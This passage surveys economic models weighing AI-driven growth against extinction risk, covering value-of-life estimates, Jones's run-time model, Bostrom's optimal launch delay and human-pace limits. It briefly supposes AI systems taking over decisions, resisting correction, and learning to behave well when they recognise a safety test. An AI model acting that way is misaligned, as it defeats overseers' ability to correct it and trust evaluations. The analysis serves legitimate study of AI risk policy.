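The economist Judith Chevalier doubts that people would really pay as much to avoid extinction as the VSL suggests. In a discussion of Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, looks at what the United States has spent on asteroid defence, including a 2022 mission that changed the path of a harmless asteroid. She puts the total, generously, at $3 billion. She estimates the yearly chance of a strike fatal to all or much of the country at 2.4 in a million, guesses that the spending has halved it, and counts ten years of benefit:

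$3 billion ÷ (0.000012 × 340 million people) ≈ $0.75 million per life

That is a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones would use for the years an average American has left a decade from now. Yet asteroid defence is popular. In a 2023 poll, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not do it.

Chevalier's number shows what Americans paid, not the most they would have paid. Someone who buys a smoke alarm for $20 might have been willing to pay $200. Chevalier assumes that each additional dollar would have bought as much safety as the last, in which case stopping at $3 billion does show the limit of what people would pay. But asteroid defenders did the cheap work first. Newberry estimates that finding the large asteroids cost about $31,600 for each life saved, and surveys have now tracked over 95% of them.

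Reducing the remaining risk costs more. Asa Palley and colleagues calculated that a new observatory in Chile was worth buying for its asteroid searches if a life is worth more than $1.18 million, and that adding a space telescope made sense above $3 million, according to the Darden School of Business. The observatory, which also has other uses, opened in 2025, and NASA plans to launch the telescope in 2027. If the government launches it for the reasons in Palley's model, it is implicitly valuing a life at $3 million or more, compared with Chevalier's figure of about a quarter of that amount.

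The risk estimate matters even more. Of Chevalier's 2.4 in a million, 1.0 is the chance that an asteroid big enough to destroy a city hits the United States, which she treats as killing everyone in the country. If it killed a million people instead, the implied value of a life would rise to about $1.2 million. The other 1.4 doesn't reflect the surveys, which found no large asteroid on course for Earth. Newberry puts the remaining risk at 1 in 120,000 per century, about 17 times lower. If such a strike would kill a quarter of Americans, the spending implies $85 million per life if it buys ten years of protection, or $8.5 million if it buys a century. These are overestimates, since part of the $3 billion paid for the surveys. The range is so wide that asteroid spending can't show whether people value preventing extinction at less than the combined value of preventing each death.

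Chevalier's point about other countries is stronger. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, which fits its lower incomes, but the rest of the world spends almost nothing and gets the same protection. AI safety research could suffer from the same free-riding. Shulman and Thornley's calculation avoids this problem for the United States, because it counts only American lives and the package still passes a cost-benefit test.

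It would not address Chevalier's other worry, that countries may respond to costly American limits on AI by taking more risks themselves. Other countries can copy published safety research without making anyone less safe, but if they use a limit as a chance to catch up, the risk that the limit was meant to remove comes back. She also notes that in 2025 the US government kept up its spending on asteroid defence while cutting its spending on AI risk, so the political will to spend Jones's sums looks distant.

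### When the payment is lost growth

Jones takes AI's arrival as given. In his model, income grows no matter how much people spend on safety, and the money they spend on it could have gone to something else. His slides list slowing down and concentrating on narrow AI, such as AI for medical research, as possible ways to lower the risk, but he doesn't estimate what either would cost.

The model fits one part of a human-pace limit well, paying people to check AI's work. One per cent of American GDP, about $300 billion a year, would employ 1.5 million reviewers at $200,000 each. A limit also delays growth, which is a different kind of sacrifice from spending.

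A limit costs little at first but, unlike spending on safety research, it can keep reducing people's income after it ends. Suppose again that AI would raise growth to 3% a year and a limit holds it to 2.5%. Income is 0.5% lower in the first year and 4.8% lower in the tenth. Over the decade people lose about 26% of a year's income, less than they would under most of Jones's spending plans. But if the limit then ends and the economy never catches up, income stays 4.8% lower, and people lose another 1.2 years' income over the next 25 years.

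A dollar of lost growth hurts less than a dollar given up today, because it comes out of a larger income. On Jones's assumptions, someone whose consumption has doubled values an extra dollar one-fourth as much as before. Richer people would also pay more for a given cut in risk.

In Jones's model, spending on safety does not change the value of the rest of life, V, but a limit that delays medicines shortens some people's lives. In the earlier example, a 0.8-year delay led to 4.8 million deaths, or about 0.06% of the world's population. An estimate that counts only lost income would miss these deaths.

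The effectiveness of the payment also changes. More money for safety research funds more research, while a limit provides more time. The value of that time depends on the rate of safety progress and on how much of the danger the limit covers, and Jones's η can't be used in place of either quantity.

Posner's closest parallel to a human-pace limit is a physics experiment. Some people feared that a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth, though most experts thought this practically impossible. The only evident way to remove the risk was to give up the research and the knowledge it would produce. Posner initially valued the collider's benefits at $250 million a year, which left $400 million after its costs. He then assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster each year and valued the cost of extinction at $600 trillion.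 On those assumptions the risk cost $500 million, more than the net benefit, so the collider was not worth running.

Parson shows how easily the result changes with the assumptions. If the annual risk is 1 in 500 million, a European team's upper limit, it costs only $10 million and the collider is worthwhile. If life is also given a conventional value, 40 to 100 times Posner's, the same risk costs $400 million to $1 billion and the collider is no longer worthwhile.

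## Models that weigh growth against catastrophe

Charles Jones's work on spending takes faster growth as given. His earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), considers a harsher choice, in which people get the growth only by running an AI that might kill everyone. Other economists who have modeled this trade-off disagree about whether going slower is safer, mostly because they assume different sources of danger.

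### How long to run a dangerous AI

Jones imagines an AI that raises growth to 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but has a constant yearly risk, δ, of killing everyone while it is in use. A planner decides how many years, T, to run it before switching it off. Consumption per person rises from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), where g is the growth rate, and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that there is no growth after the AI is switched off.

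One more year of AI makes everyone richer by a fraction g. It also brings a chance δ of losing a life in which each year is worth v years' consumption. The planner should therefore keep going until

v = g / δ

Jones values a year of American life at about $250,000 and puts consumption at about $40,000 a person, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6. If the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1%, g/δ, the ratio of growth to risk, is 10. Another year of AI then adds 10% to consumption against an expected loss equivalent to 6%, so the AI is worth running. As people get richer, v rises, and the planner stops the AI when v reaches 10. If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is already below v, so the AI is never worth switching on.

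How long v takes to climb from 6 to 10 depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction. When γ is 2, as in Jones's spending paper, a dollar is worth only a quarter as much to someone whose consumption has doubled. At a yearly risk of 1%, the best choices are:

| γ | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk |
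|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Suppose being dead counts as 0 and an average American life today counts as 6. If γ is 2, no rise in consumption can lift the value of life above 7, so the planner risks losing 6 to gain at most 1. If γ is 1, there is no ceiling, and a 55-fold rise in consumption takes the value of life from 6 to 10. The planner would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for that gain. Most estimates of γ are above 1, and Jones finds the conclusions from low values unappealing.

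He calls his risk figures "completely made up", and small changes to the other inputs matter too. In the spending paper he puts consumption at $56,000, which would make a year of life worth about 4.5 years' consumption and the AI with a 2% yearly risk worth running for a while. People would also disagree depending on how much they consume. If γ is 2, v is only 2.5 for someone who consumes half the average, but 13 for someone who consumes twice the average, and the bigger consumer would refuse even the AI with a 1% risk.

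A human-pace limit would change both growth and risk. If it halved both, the planner would run the AI for twice as long and end up with the same wealth and total risk. The limit helps only if it reduces risk by a larger proportion than growth. Suppose checking lowers growth from 10% to 5% and the yearly risk from 2% to 0.5%. The ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, then rises from 5 to 10. If γ is 2, an AI that was too dangerous to use becomes worth running for nine years, at a total risk of about 4%.

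Jones's planner has no source of growth other than the AI, which overstates the benefit of running it. An extension on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year when the AI is off. With γ just above 1, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15.

### Why longer lives change the answer

In Jones's second model, people either adopt the AI permanently or never adopt it. Without it, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With it, they face a one-time risk of extinction on the day of adoption. The table gives the largest risk worth taking.

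| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption justifies only a 7.1% risk of catastrophe. Raising utility from 6 to its ceiling of 7 would justify a risk of at most one in seven, or 14%, but ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk.

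Halving the death rate justifies a far larger risk because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do. Jones describes them as "in the same units" as the extinction risk. He discounts the future at an effective 1% a year, so it is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 years of life with a 1% death rate and about 67 with a 0.5% death rate. A 75% chance of 67 years is as good as 50 years for certain, so people would accept up to a 25% risk of extinction even if AI made nobody richer. With much less discounting, the acceptable risk rises above 90%.

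These percentages come from comparing having the AI with never having it, so they overstate the harm of a delay. If AI would cut the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, waiting two years for it would lead to about one extra death per hundred people. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people would disagree and accept less risk.

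### Waiting for bad news

Jones's planner knows the odds. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, studied a planner who has to find them out. A new technology can spread through every part of the economy and grows faster than the old one, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some industries that have adopted it will be unable to go back. An industry should adopt it when

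gain from using it this year > chance that disaster strikes this year × chance of being unable to go back × later losses

Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated risk of one, so industries should adopt AI gradually, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. If every industry could always reverse its adoption, none would have a reason to wait.

In their example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, on average after 20 years. Half of the industries using the new technology could not go back to the old one, and the damage would be one to five times their output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. The table applies their formula to a new technology that grows by either 2.6% or 3.8% a year.

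| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Industries using the technology, 2.6% growth | Industries using the technology, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly than a slower-growing one after the first couple of decades. They assume that a more capable technology does more harm if it goes wrong. Also, when a technology grows almost as fast as people discount the future, most of its value lies far ahead, so a short delay loses little of it. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead justifies faster, though still gradual, adoption.

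The planner in this model doesn't dislike risk, so waiting has value only because of information and irreversibility. In the model, the information arrives over time, no matter how few industries use the technology. But if people find out what goes wrong with AI mainly by using it, slow adoption also delays the discovery. Acemoglu and Lensman mention this and suggest that a few industries might experiment first. Their assumption fits misuse that becomes visible in research or in other countries better than failures that appear only when thousands of AI agents work together.

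Private companies would adopt too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on use would slow them down, but a single rate for all industries can't change the order in which they adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that if the most dangerous uses are also the most profitable, the technology should be kept out of those industries until it has a longer record. A human-pace limit that was strict for power grids and light for ranking molecules would follow the same principle, but it would slow the dangerous uses instead of banning them.

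### Growing rich enough to be safe

In *Life and Growth* (2016), Jones argued that as people get richer, they may do best to slow growth or redirect research towards saving lives. In one of his models, each new technology carries some chance of disaster, like a turn at Russian roulette, however quickly new technologies arrive. Slowing down therefore only postpones the risk from later technologies, whereas stopping avoids it.

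Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster progress usually makes humanity safer in the long run. In their main model, the danger comes from living with existing technologies, such as nuclear weapons. If the world needs a century of progress to reach safety and faces a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year until then, the total risk is about 10%. At twice the speed, reaching safety takes 50 years and the total risk falls to about 5%. If progress stopped, the yearly risk would continue forever, and catastrophe would eventually become almost certain.

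This works only if technology becomes safe, and they argue that wealth could make it so. As people grow richer, they value an extra dollar less and their lives more, so they give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk rises at first but later falls. A γ above 1, which makes Jones's planner cautious, also makes long-run survival possible here.

The argument also depends on how well spending reduces risk. In their model,

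yearly risk = k × A^α × x^β

where k is a constant, A is what society could consume and x is the share it does consume, the rest going to safety. In their simulation α is 1 and β is 2. If income doubles and people consume all of it, the risk doubles. If they put all the new income into safety, x falls to a half and the risk becomes 2 × ¼, half of what it was. Safety spending can win only if β is larger than α. Otherwise, no amount of growth makes the world safe unless consumption falls towards zero. In an early draft, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe may be impossible to avoid if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and research quickly becomes less productive.

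In their own simulation, the gain from speed is modest. The yearly risk today is 0.1%, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving for good. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. By the same reasoning, a ten-year halt at today's level of danger would add about one percentage point of risk. That increase is real, but it would be small if the halt removed several points of risk from AI.

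The planner also has to choose safety spending well. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early draft, objected that even rich countries may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result. They also accept that the result applies to progress as a whole, and AI may make it faster to produce viruses before it does the same for vaccines.

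The speed of progress can itself add risk, and this matters most for a human-pace limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a yearly risk that grows with the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, as in Jones's Russian roulette model, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the time taken to make the same progress, so the total risk stays the same unless policy changes. If ζ is 2, the total risk doubles. People checking twice as much work in the same time may well miss more than twice as many errors, which would put ζ above 1, and slowing down would then reduce the total risk.

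Suppose that at full speed the risk from living with existing technology totals 2% and the risk from haste totals 8%, with ζ equal to 2.

| Speed | Danger from existing technology | Danger from haste | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2% | 8% | 10% |
| Half | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| A quarter | 8% | 2% | 10% |

Half speed is safest here, and going slower reduces both growth and safety. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, takes this to mean that cautious people should direct change rather than slow it. However, a passage it quotes from the paper says that faster growth raises the risk from experiments if that risk increases more than in proportion to their number, and nobody has measured ζ for AI.

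### Whether people keep the decisions

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, bring in the question of who decides. They consider transformative AI, which would do every economically valuable task better than people, and split the path to disaster into four steps. The AI arrives with probability p₁ and takes over the important decisions with probability p₂. It then has the wrong goals with probability p₃. If its goals are right at first, it may still resist correction when circumstances change, with probability p₄. The chance of disaster is

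p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄]

If all four probabilities are 50%, the chance of disaster is 19%. A human-pace limit would lower p₂, the chance of a takeover, by keeping people in charge. Reducing p₂ from 50% to 10% would cut the chance of disaster to under 4%. These probabilities are illustrations, not forecasts, but under the formula the limit would reduce risk in proportion to how far it lowers p₂.

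Keeping decisions with people would also mean giving up a great deal of growth. Growiec and Prettner think that growth can explode only if AI makes the decisions, since slow human decisions would delay everything else. In their calculations, the economy grows by 1.75% a year while people decide. After a takeover by a well-behaved AI, growth could approach the rate at which computing hardware has improved, 20 to 30% a year. At 20%, the economy would be about six times as large after ten years, compared with about 1.2 times at 1.75%.

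They still conclude that society should spend a great deal to reduce the risk, and that if it can't eliminate the risk, it may be better off without transformative AI. As with Jones, this holds if satisfaction has an upper limit and can reverse if it doesn't. Unlike Jones, they allow for disasters long after AI arrives, for example from side effects that build up as the economy grows.

Growiec and Prettner's all-or-nothing choice probably exaggerates how much growth a human-pace limit would sacrifice. People who approve a month's plan leave far more to AI than people who approve every step, so growth with monthly approval could be well above 1.75%. Growiec and Prettner are unsure that any such arrangement would last, because companies that handed decisions to AI would outcompete those that didn't.

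### When science itself adds danger

Matt Clancy's trillion-dollar estimate leaves out harm, but his earlier model, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), includes it. More science raises incomes and improves health but may also make catastrophes more likely, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the size of the added danger. For instance, a typical year of progress adds about 0.1 years to American life expectancy. Someone with 40 years left would lose the same amount, on average, from a 0.25% chance of dying now. If a year's science raised the risk of a fatal catastrophe by more than 0.25 percentage points, the health gain alone would not make up for it.

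The table sets the five models side by side.

| Model | What people choose | What they learn | What favours speed | What favours slowness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | How long to run AI, or whether to adopt it | Nothing | Longer lives; γ near 1 | γ of 2 or more |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | When each industry adopts | Whether a disaster is coming | Small or reversible damage | Large, irreversible damage |
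| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | How much to give up for safety | Nothing | Danger that lasts until technology is safe | Danger that rises steeply with haste |
| Growiec and Prettner | Whether to accept AI that takes over | Nothing | No ceiling on satisfaction | A ceiling on satisfaction |
| Clancy | Whether to do more science | Nothing | Large gains in income and health | New technology that adds much danger |

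### Using the delay for safety research

In these models, time alone does not make AI safer, though Acemoglu and Lensman's planner gains information by waiting. The forum extension of Jones's model lets a pause reduce the risk. It assumes an AI that brings 30% growth at a 1% yearly risk, and a six-month pause that lowers the risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause is worthwhile only if γ is low and either people discount the future very little or the pause achieves the larger reduction. Otherwise, the loss from delayed growth outweighs the gain in safety. A separate calculation of the best length for a pause contained an error, and the corrected code favours pausing in some cases where the original did not.

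Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes in more detail how a leading AI company could use the time. He starts from the AI Futures Project's assumption that at full speed AI would go from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance that people lose control. Slowing down alone would increase that risk, because the company would still take every risky step and dangerous models would be in use for longer.

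Gan's company instead begins by putting all its chips into safety research. Its computing power quadruples every year, so after a year it can run the full-speed programme with an eighth of its chips, rather than the half it needed at the start, and keep using the rest to improve safety. The risk falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including all the value from the first two.

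The 8% figure is based on the assumption that safety research is productive enough to keep the monthly risk below a fixed ceiling without delaying any milestone by more than a year. If its productivity is below 57% of Gan's central value, no plan can meet both conditions. His central value comes from the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements, and a regulator would have to choose the rules before knowing the true productivity.

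## How long a delay is worth its cost

In Gan's model, a rival limits how long a country can delay. The philosopher Bostrom instead looks for the delay that gives people now alive the longest expected lives. Delaying superintelligence gives researchers time to make it safer, but people keep dying of ordinary causes in the meantime, and some of them would otherwise have lived to benefit from it.

### Surgery for a fatal illness

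Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient runs a small risk of death every day, and the risk adds up. The operation might kill the patient at once or give them many more years. Waiting makes sense if a better surgeon will arrive soon, but not if the patient will probably die first.

He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens expected life when

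(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

and that holds for any x below 97%.

The yearly death rate in this example falls by 97%, from 1 in 40 to 1 in 1,400. The highest tolerable risk always equals the percentage cut in the death rate, so the result is just the assumption about medicine in another form. If success added only 20 years of life, the highest tolerable risk would be 33%. If it prevented a tenth of deaths, the figure would be 10%.

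### The timing formula

Few policies involve a choice between now and never, so Bostrom next lets people choose the launch date. Background mortality before the launch is m0 = 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and it falls to m1 = 1/1400 after a successful one. The extinction risk starts at p0 and falls at the safety progress rate, g. With r = −ln(1 − g), the risk after t years is p0 × e^(−rt), and the delay that maximises life expectancy is

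t* = (1/r) × ln[ p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1) ]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

The formula compares what people gain and lose by waiting a little longer. Suppose the risk is 20% and safety progress is 20% a year, so that r is 0.223. At first, waiting reduces the risk by about 4.5 percentage points a year. Each point is worth 14 years of expected life, so the gain is about 62 years. But 2.5% of people would die during the year and lose an 80% chance of 1,400 more years. The average loss is 28 years, so waiting is clearly better.

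As the risk falls, each further year of research removes less of it. The gain and the loss are equal, and people should launch, when

risk = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

The starting risk does not appear in this expression. It affects only how long people take to reach the launch point. Three cases show how the two formulas work together:

| Starting risk | Safety progress | Value in square brackets | Risk at which to launch | Best delay |
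|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% a year | 2.04 | 9.8% | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 10% a year | 2.68 | 18.6% | 9.4 years |
| 5% | 20% a year | 0.51 | Already below 9.8% | None |

In the first case, waiting 3.2 years raises life expectancy from 1,120 years to about 1,169. Waiting more than 7.7 years would be worse than not waiting. A 9.8% chance of killing everyone is still very high, and people accept it here only because waiting another year would lower their life expectancy.

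The next table gives the best delay for a wider range of assumptions. Most of the delays come from Bostrom's table, but the row for 20% progress and the 31.4-year delay come from his formula. His table lists that delay as 14.3 years, an error that a reader pointed out.

| Safety progress | Risk at which to launch | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 69% | None | None | None | 31.4 years |
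| 10% a year | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 20% a year | 9.8% | None | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 10.2 years |
| 50% a year | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% a year | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The longest delays are worthwhile when progress is moderate, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless unless the risk is extreme, and very fast progress soon completes the work.

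Nobody knows how fast safety will progress, so people could easily choose the wrong delay. Suppose the starting risk is 20% and they wait 3.2 years because they expect progress of 20% a year. If progress is 50% a year, they gain nearly 150 years of life expectancy compared with launching at once. If it is 10%, they lose about nine years, and if it is 1%, about 75. Waiting a few years is therefore a good bet at this level of risk unless safety research makes almost no progress.

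### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. The table shows how each affects two of the cases. The figures in the middle column come from his formulas, because his tables do not include 20% progress.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, 20% progress | 50% risk, 10% progress |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 3.2 years | 9.4 years |
| Later years count for less, at 3% a year | 3.7 years | 11.3 years |
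| The same, and life after launch is twice as good | 1.5 years | 6.7 years |
| The same, and each extra year of life is worth a little less | 2.7 years | 8.4 years |

With a 5% risk and 20% progress, launching at once stays best under all four sets of assumptions.

Discounting has a modest effect on the best delay but greatly lowers the highest tolerable risk in the choice between now and never. At a 3% discount rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and the 40 years people already expect are worth 18. Superintelligence then offers less than twice what they have, so the highest tolerable risk drops from 97% to 44%.

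If life after the launch would also be much better, waiting postpones those benefits, so the best delay is shorter. But even if life afterwards were infinitely good, people facing a 50% risk and 10% progress should still wait 3.6 years, because waiting improves their chance of getting that life at all. A higher discount rate pushes the best launch date back in the basic model, but brings it forward if the difference in quality is big enough.

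The last row accounts for people's aversion to risk. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. He uses a figure from health economics that makes a doubled lifespan about 1.7 times as valuable, rather than twice as valuable. Such estimates come from people thinking about ordinary lifespans, so applying them to lifespans of centuries is a guess.

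Changes in background mortality can matter more. If other medical advances halved the death rate to 1 in 80, the best delay in the first case would almost double, to 6.2 years. Bostrom says even the prospect of such advances would justify waiting longer. If doctors expected to cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would lead to about as many deaths as a delay of under ten years does today. He thinks a sudden change in mortality around the arrival of AGI is more likely to be an increase, because trials slow the arrival of new medicines but not of engineered viruses, swarms of armed drones or wars.

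### Speed first, then a short pause

The basic model assumes that safety research progresses at the same rate every year. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once researchers can study an actual AGI, so his staged model uses a rate that changes over time. In most versions, research cuts the remaining risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the following five years, and 2% after that. With the 5% rate, a 20% risk would fall to 14% after 3.6 months, 10.5% after 16 months and 8.1% after more than six years.

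The table shows his best pauses after AGI arrives, assuming a 3% discount rate, a doubled quality of life and some caution. The starting risk is the risk of launching today, which research before AGI reduces by 5% a year.

| Years until AGI | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 5.0 years |
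| 10 | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | None | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

Many of the best pauses end at 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because those are the moments when progress slows.

He then assumes that people can also speed up the arrival of AGI. If AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 20%, the best plan is to build it immediately and pause for 1.3 years before launch, which is 3.7 years earlier than it would otherwise launch. A year of waiting before AGI removes only about one percentage point of risk, while 2.5% of people die. The first 3.6 months of the pause after AGI remove six points. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the starting risk is 80%, hurrying no longer helps, and the best plan is to let AGI arrive on time and then pause for 2.2 years.

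The case for speed depends on almost all the danger coming from the launch. In Gan's model, danger builds up along the way, and a pause at the end can't undo an earlier disaster. That is why his company does its safety research first. He accepts that later research may be more productive and that early knowledge may lose some of its value as models change. The attack by a swarm of agents that Amodei describes happened before anyone had built superintelligence, which supports Gan's assumption that the danger starts early. Bostrom's plan also depends on people stopping once they have AGI, after years of competing to build it.

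### Letting tests decide

If people fix the launch date in advance, they can't use what they learn while they wait. In another version, Bostrom assumes nobody knows how dangerous the first AGI is. Its risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test, and the system fails the test with a probability equal to its current risk. People then decide whether to launch or keep working.

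If AGI were available now, the best policy without safety tests would be to wait 3.9 years before launching any system. With tests, the average wait would be 1.4 years for a system with an initial risk of 1% and 8.9 years for one with an initial risk of 99%. Across all systems, testing raises the average wait to about five years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a similar scenario with faster research in the middle years, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly increases the risk at launch, because people launch sooner when a system keeps passing.

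The gains are small, at most 3.6% of total value, partly because he assumes the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. His model also leaves out the possibility that a system that starts out extremely dangerous could learn to behave well when it recognises a test, which would make passing a test less reassuring.

### Adapting the model to a human-pace limit

Bostrom assumes that people get none of the benefits of superintelligence until a single launch date and then get all of them. He says the real process will probably be more gradual but expects the same considerations to apply. Under a human-pace limit, scientists keep using AI, and some medicines still arrive. t* then becomes the date when people lift the limit.

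One way to adapt the formula is to let k be the share of the benefit that people lose while the limit lasts. The death rate under the limit is then

mL = m1 + k × (m0 − m1)

and mL replaces m0 in the timing formula. If k is 1, people lose the whole benefit and the original formula returns. The results are:

| Share of the benefit lost | 5% risk, 20% progress | 20% risk, 20% progress | 50% risk, 10% progress |
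|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 3.2 years | 9.4 years |
| Half | None | 6.1 years | 15.0 years |
| A quarter | 2.9 years | 9.1 years | 21.1 years |
| A tenth | 6.9 years | 13.1 years | 29.5 years |

Halving the loss lengthens the best delay by slightly less than the time safety research takes to halve the risk, which is 3.1 years at 20% progress. If Aguirre is right that people with good tools could get almost everything they want from AI, the last row applies, and long limits would be worth their cost even at a 5% risk. Nobody has measured k, and it probably differs between fields.

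These delays are too long if the limit reduces risk by less than the formula assumes. If only half of a 20% risk comes from work that the limit covers, the limit acts on a risk of 10%. That halves its benefit and cuts the best delay from 6.1 years to about 3.

Systems already in use can also cause disasters while the limit lasts. If they had a 1% chance of causing extinction each year, and only lifting the limit would remove that danger, the best delay would be 3.6 years instead of 6.1. If the limit made those systems safer, the best delay would shorten by less.

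If the limit also slowed safety research from 20% to 10% a year, the best delay would hardly change, at 6.3 years, but the risk when people lifted the limit would be about 10% instead of 5%.

The best delay would also differ between fields, so a government could lift the limit on AI that ranks drug molecules long before it lifted the limit on agents that run power grids.

### Objections to the model

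Bostrom may underrate the chance that people will live much longer without superintelligence. Ordinary research might achieve this, and so might AI built only for medicine. One reader complained that Bostrom models many rates of safety progress but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom's reply gave no estimate either. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would lengthen the best delay, but said it had been slow so far. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which gives another reason to pause as late as possible. In his staged model, if AGI were available now and the starting risk were 50%, a fall in the death rate to 1 in 1,400 would lengthen the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. At a 1.5% discount rate, it would be 14.9 years.

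The 1,400 years is also an assumption, which Bostrom says he picked "somewhat arbitrarily" to make a point. Another reader suggested that a million years would make immediate launch best in almost every case. That is wrong for the timing formula, as the table shows for 20% safety progress:

| Effect of superintelligence on the death rate | Life expectancy | Best delay at 20% risk | Best delay at 5% risk |
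|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by a tenth | 44 years | 13.4 years | 7.2 years |
| Falls by a third | 60 years | 8.0 years | 1.8 years |
| Falls to 1 in 1,400 | 1,400 years | 3.2 years | None |
| Falls to zero | No limit | 3.1 years | None |

Making life endless, rather than 1,400 years long, shortens the best delay by about a month. A smaller medical gain lengthens it by years, so the best delay is short only if superintelligence ends most deaths. The speed of medical progress after the launch matters much less. If trials held the new treatments back for eight years, the best delay would still be 3.2 years, because the eight years would follow the launch whenever it came.

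Many people may not want centuries of life. Another reader noted that societies give extreme longevity almost no priority, and that many people see it as a selfish wish of the very rich. Bostrom thinks people undervalue long life because they picture illness and loneliness. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show that someone of 40 would risk death for a chance to reach 1,000. The 60-year row is the relevant one for anyone who cares only about living to a normal old age.

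Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. The staged model supports this reading, since at most levels of risk its best plan is to build AGI sooner. The basic model doesn't, because at a 20% risk and moderate to fast safety progress the best delay is between eight months and three years. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy. He counts only people who already exist, so every delay in the tables is shorter than it would be if future generations counted too.

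The last difficulty is that nobody sets the date alone. Bostrom writes as if someone could control the timing, though he says that no such person exists and that attempts to slow AI can backfire. Critics of a moratorium argue that every country would have a reason to break it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models great-power competition and finds that a moratorium on superintelligence does not have to go against a country's self-interest. This makes an agreement possible, but each government would still have to trust the others to keep it.

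Wang estimates American developers' lead at six to nine months. Without an agreement, that gives them time for the 3.6-month pause in the staged model, when safety research moves fastest, but not for the 1.3 years the model favours at higher risks or the 3.2 years of the first case.

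## Whose gains and losses are counted

The delays Bostrom finds best last only a few years, partly because he counts only people who are already alive. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. On an impersonal view, possible future people also count, so the loss from extinction would include all the lives that might have followed, as well as those of the eight billion people now alive.

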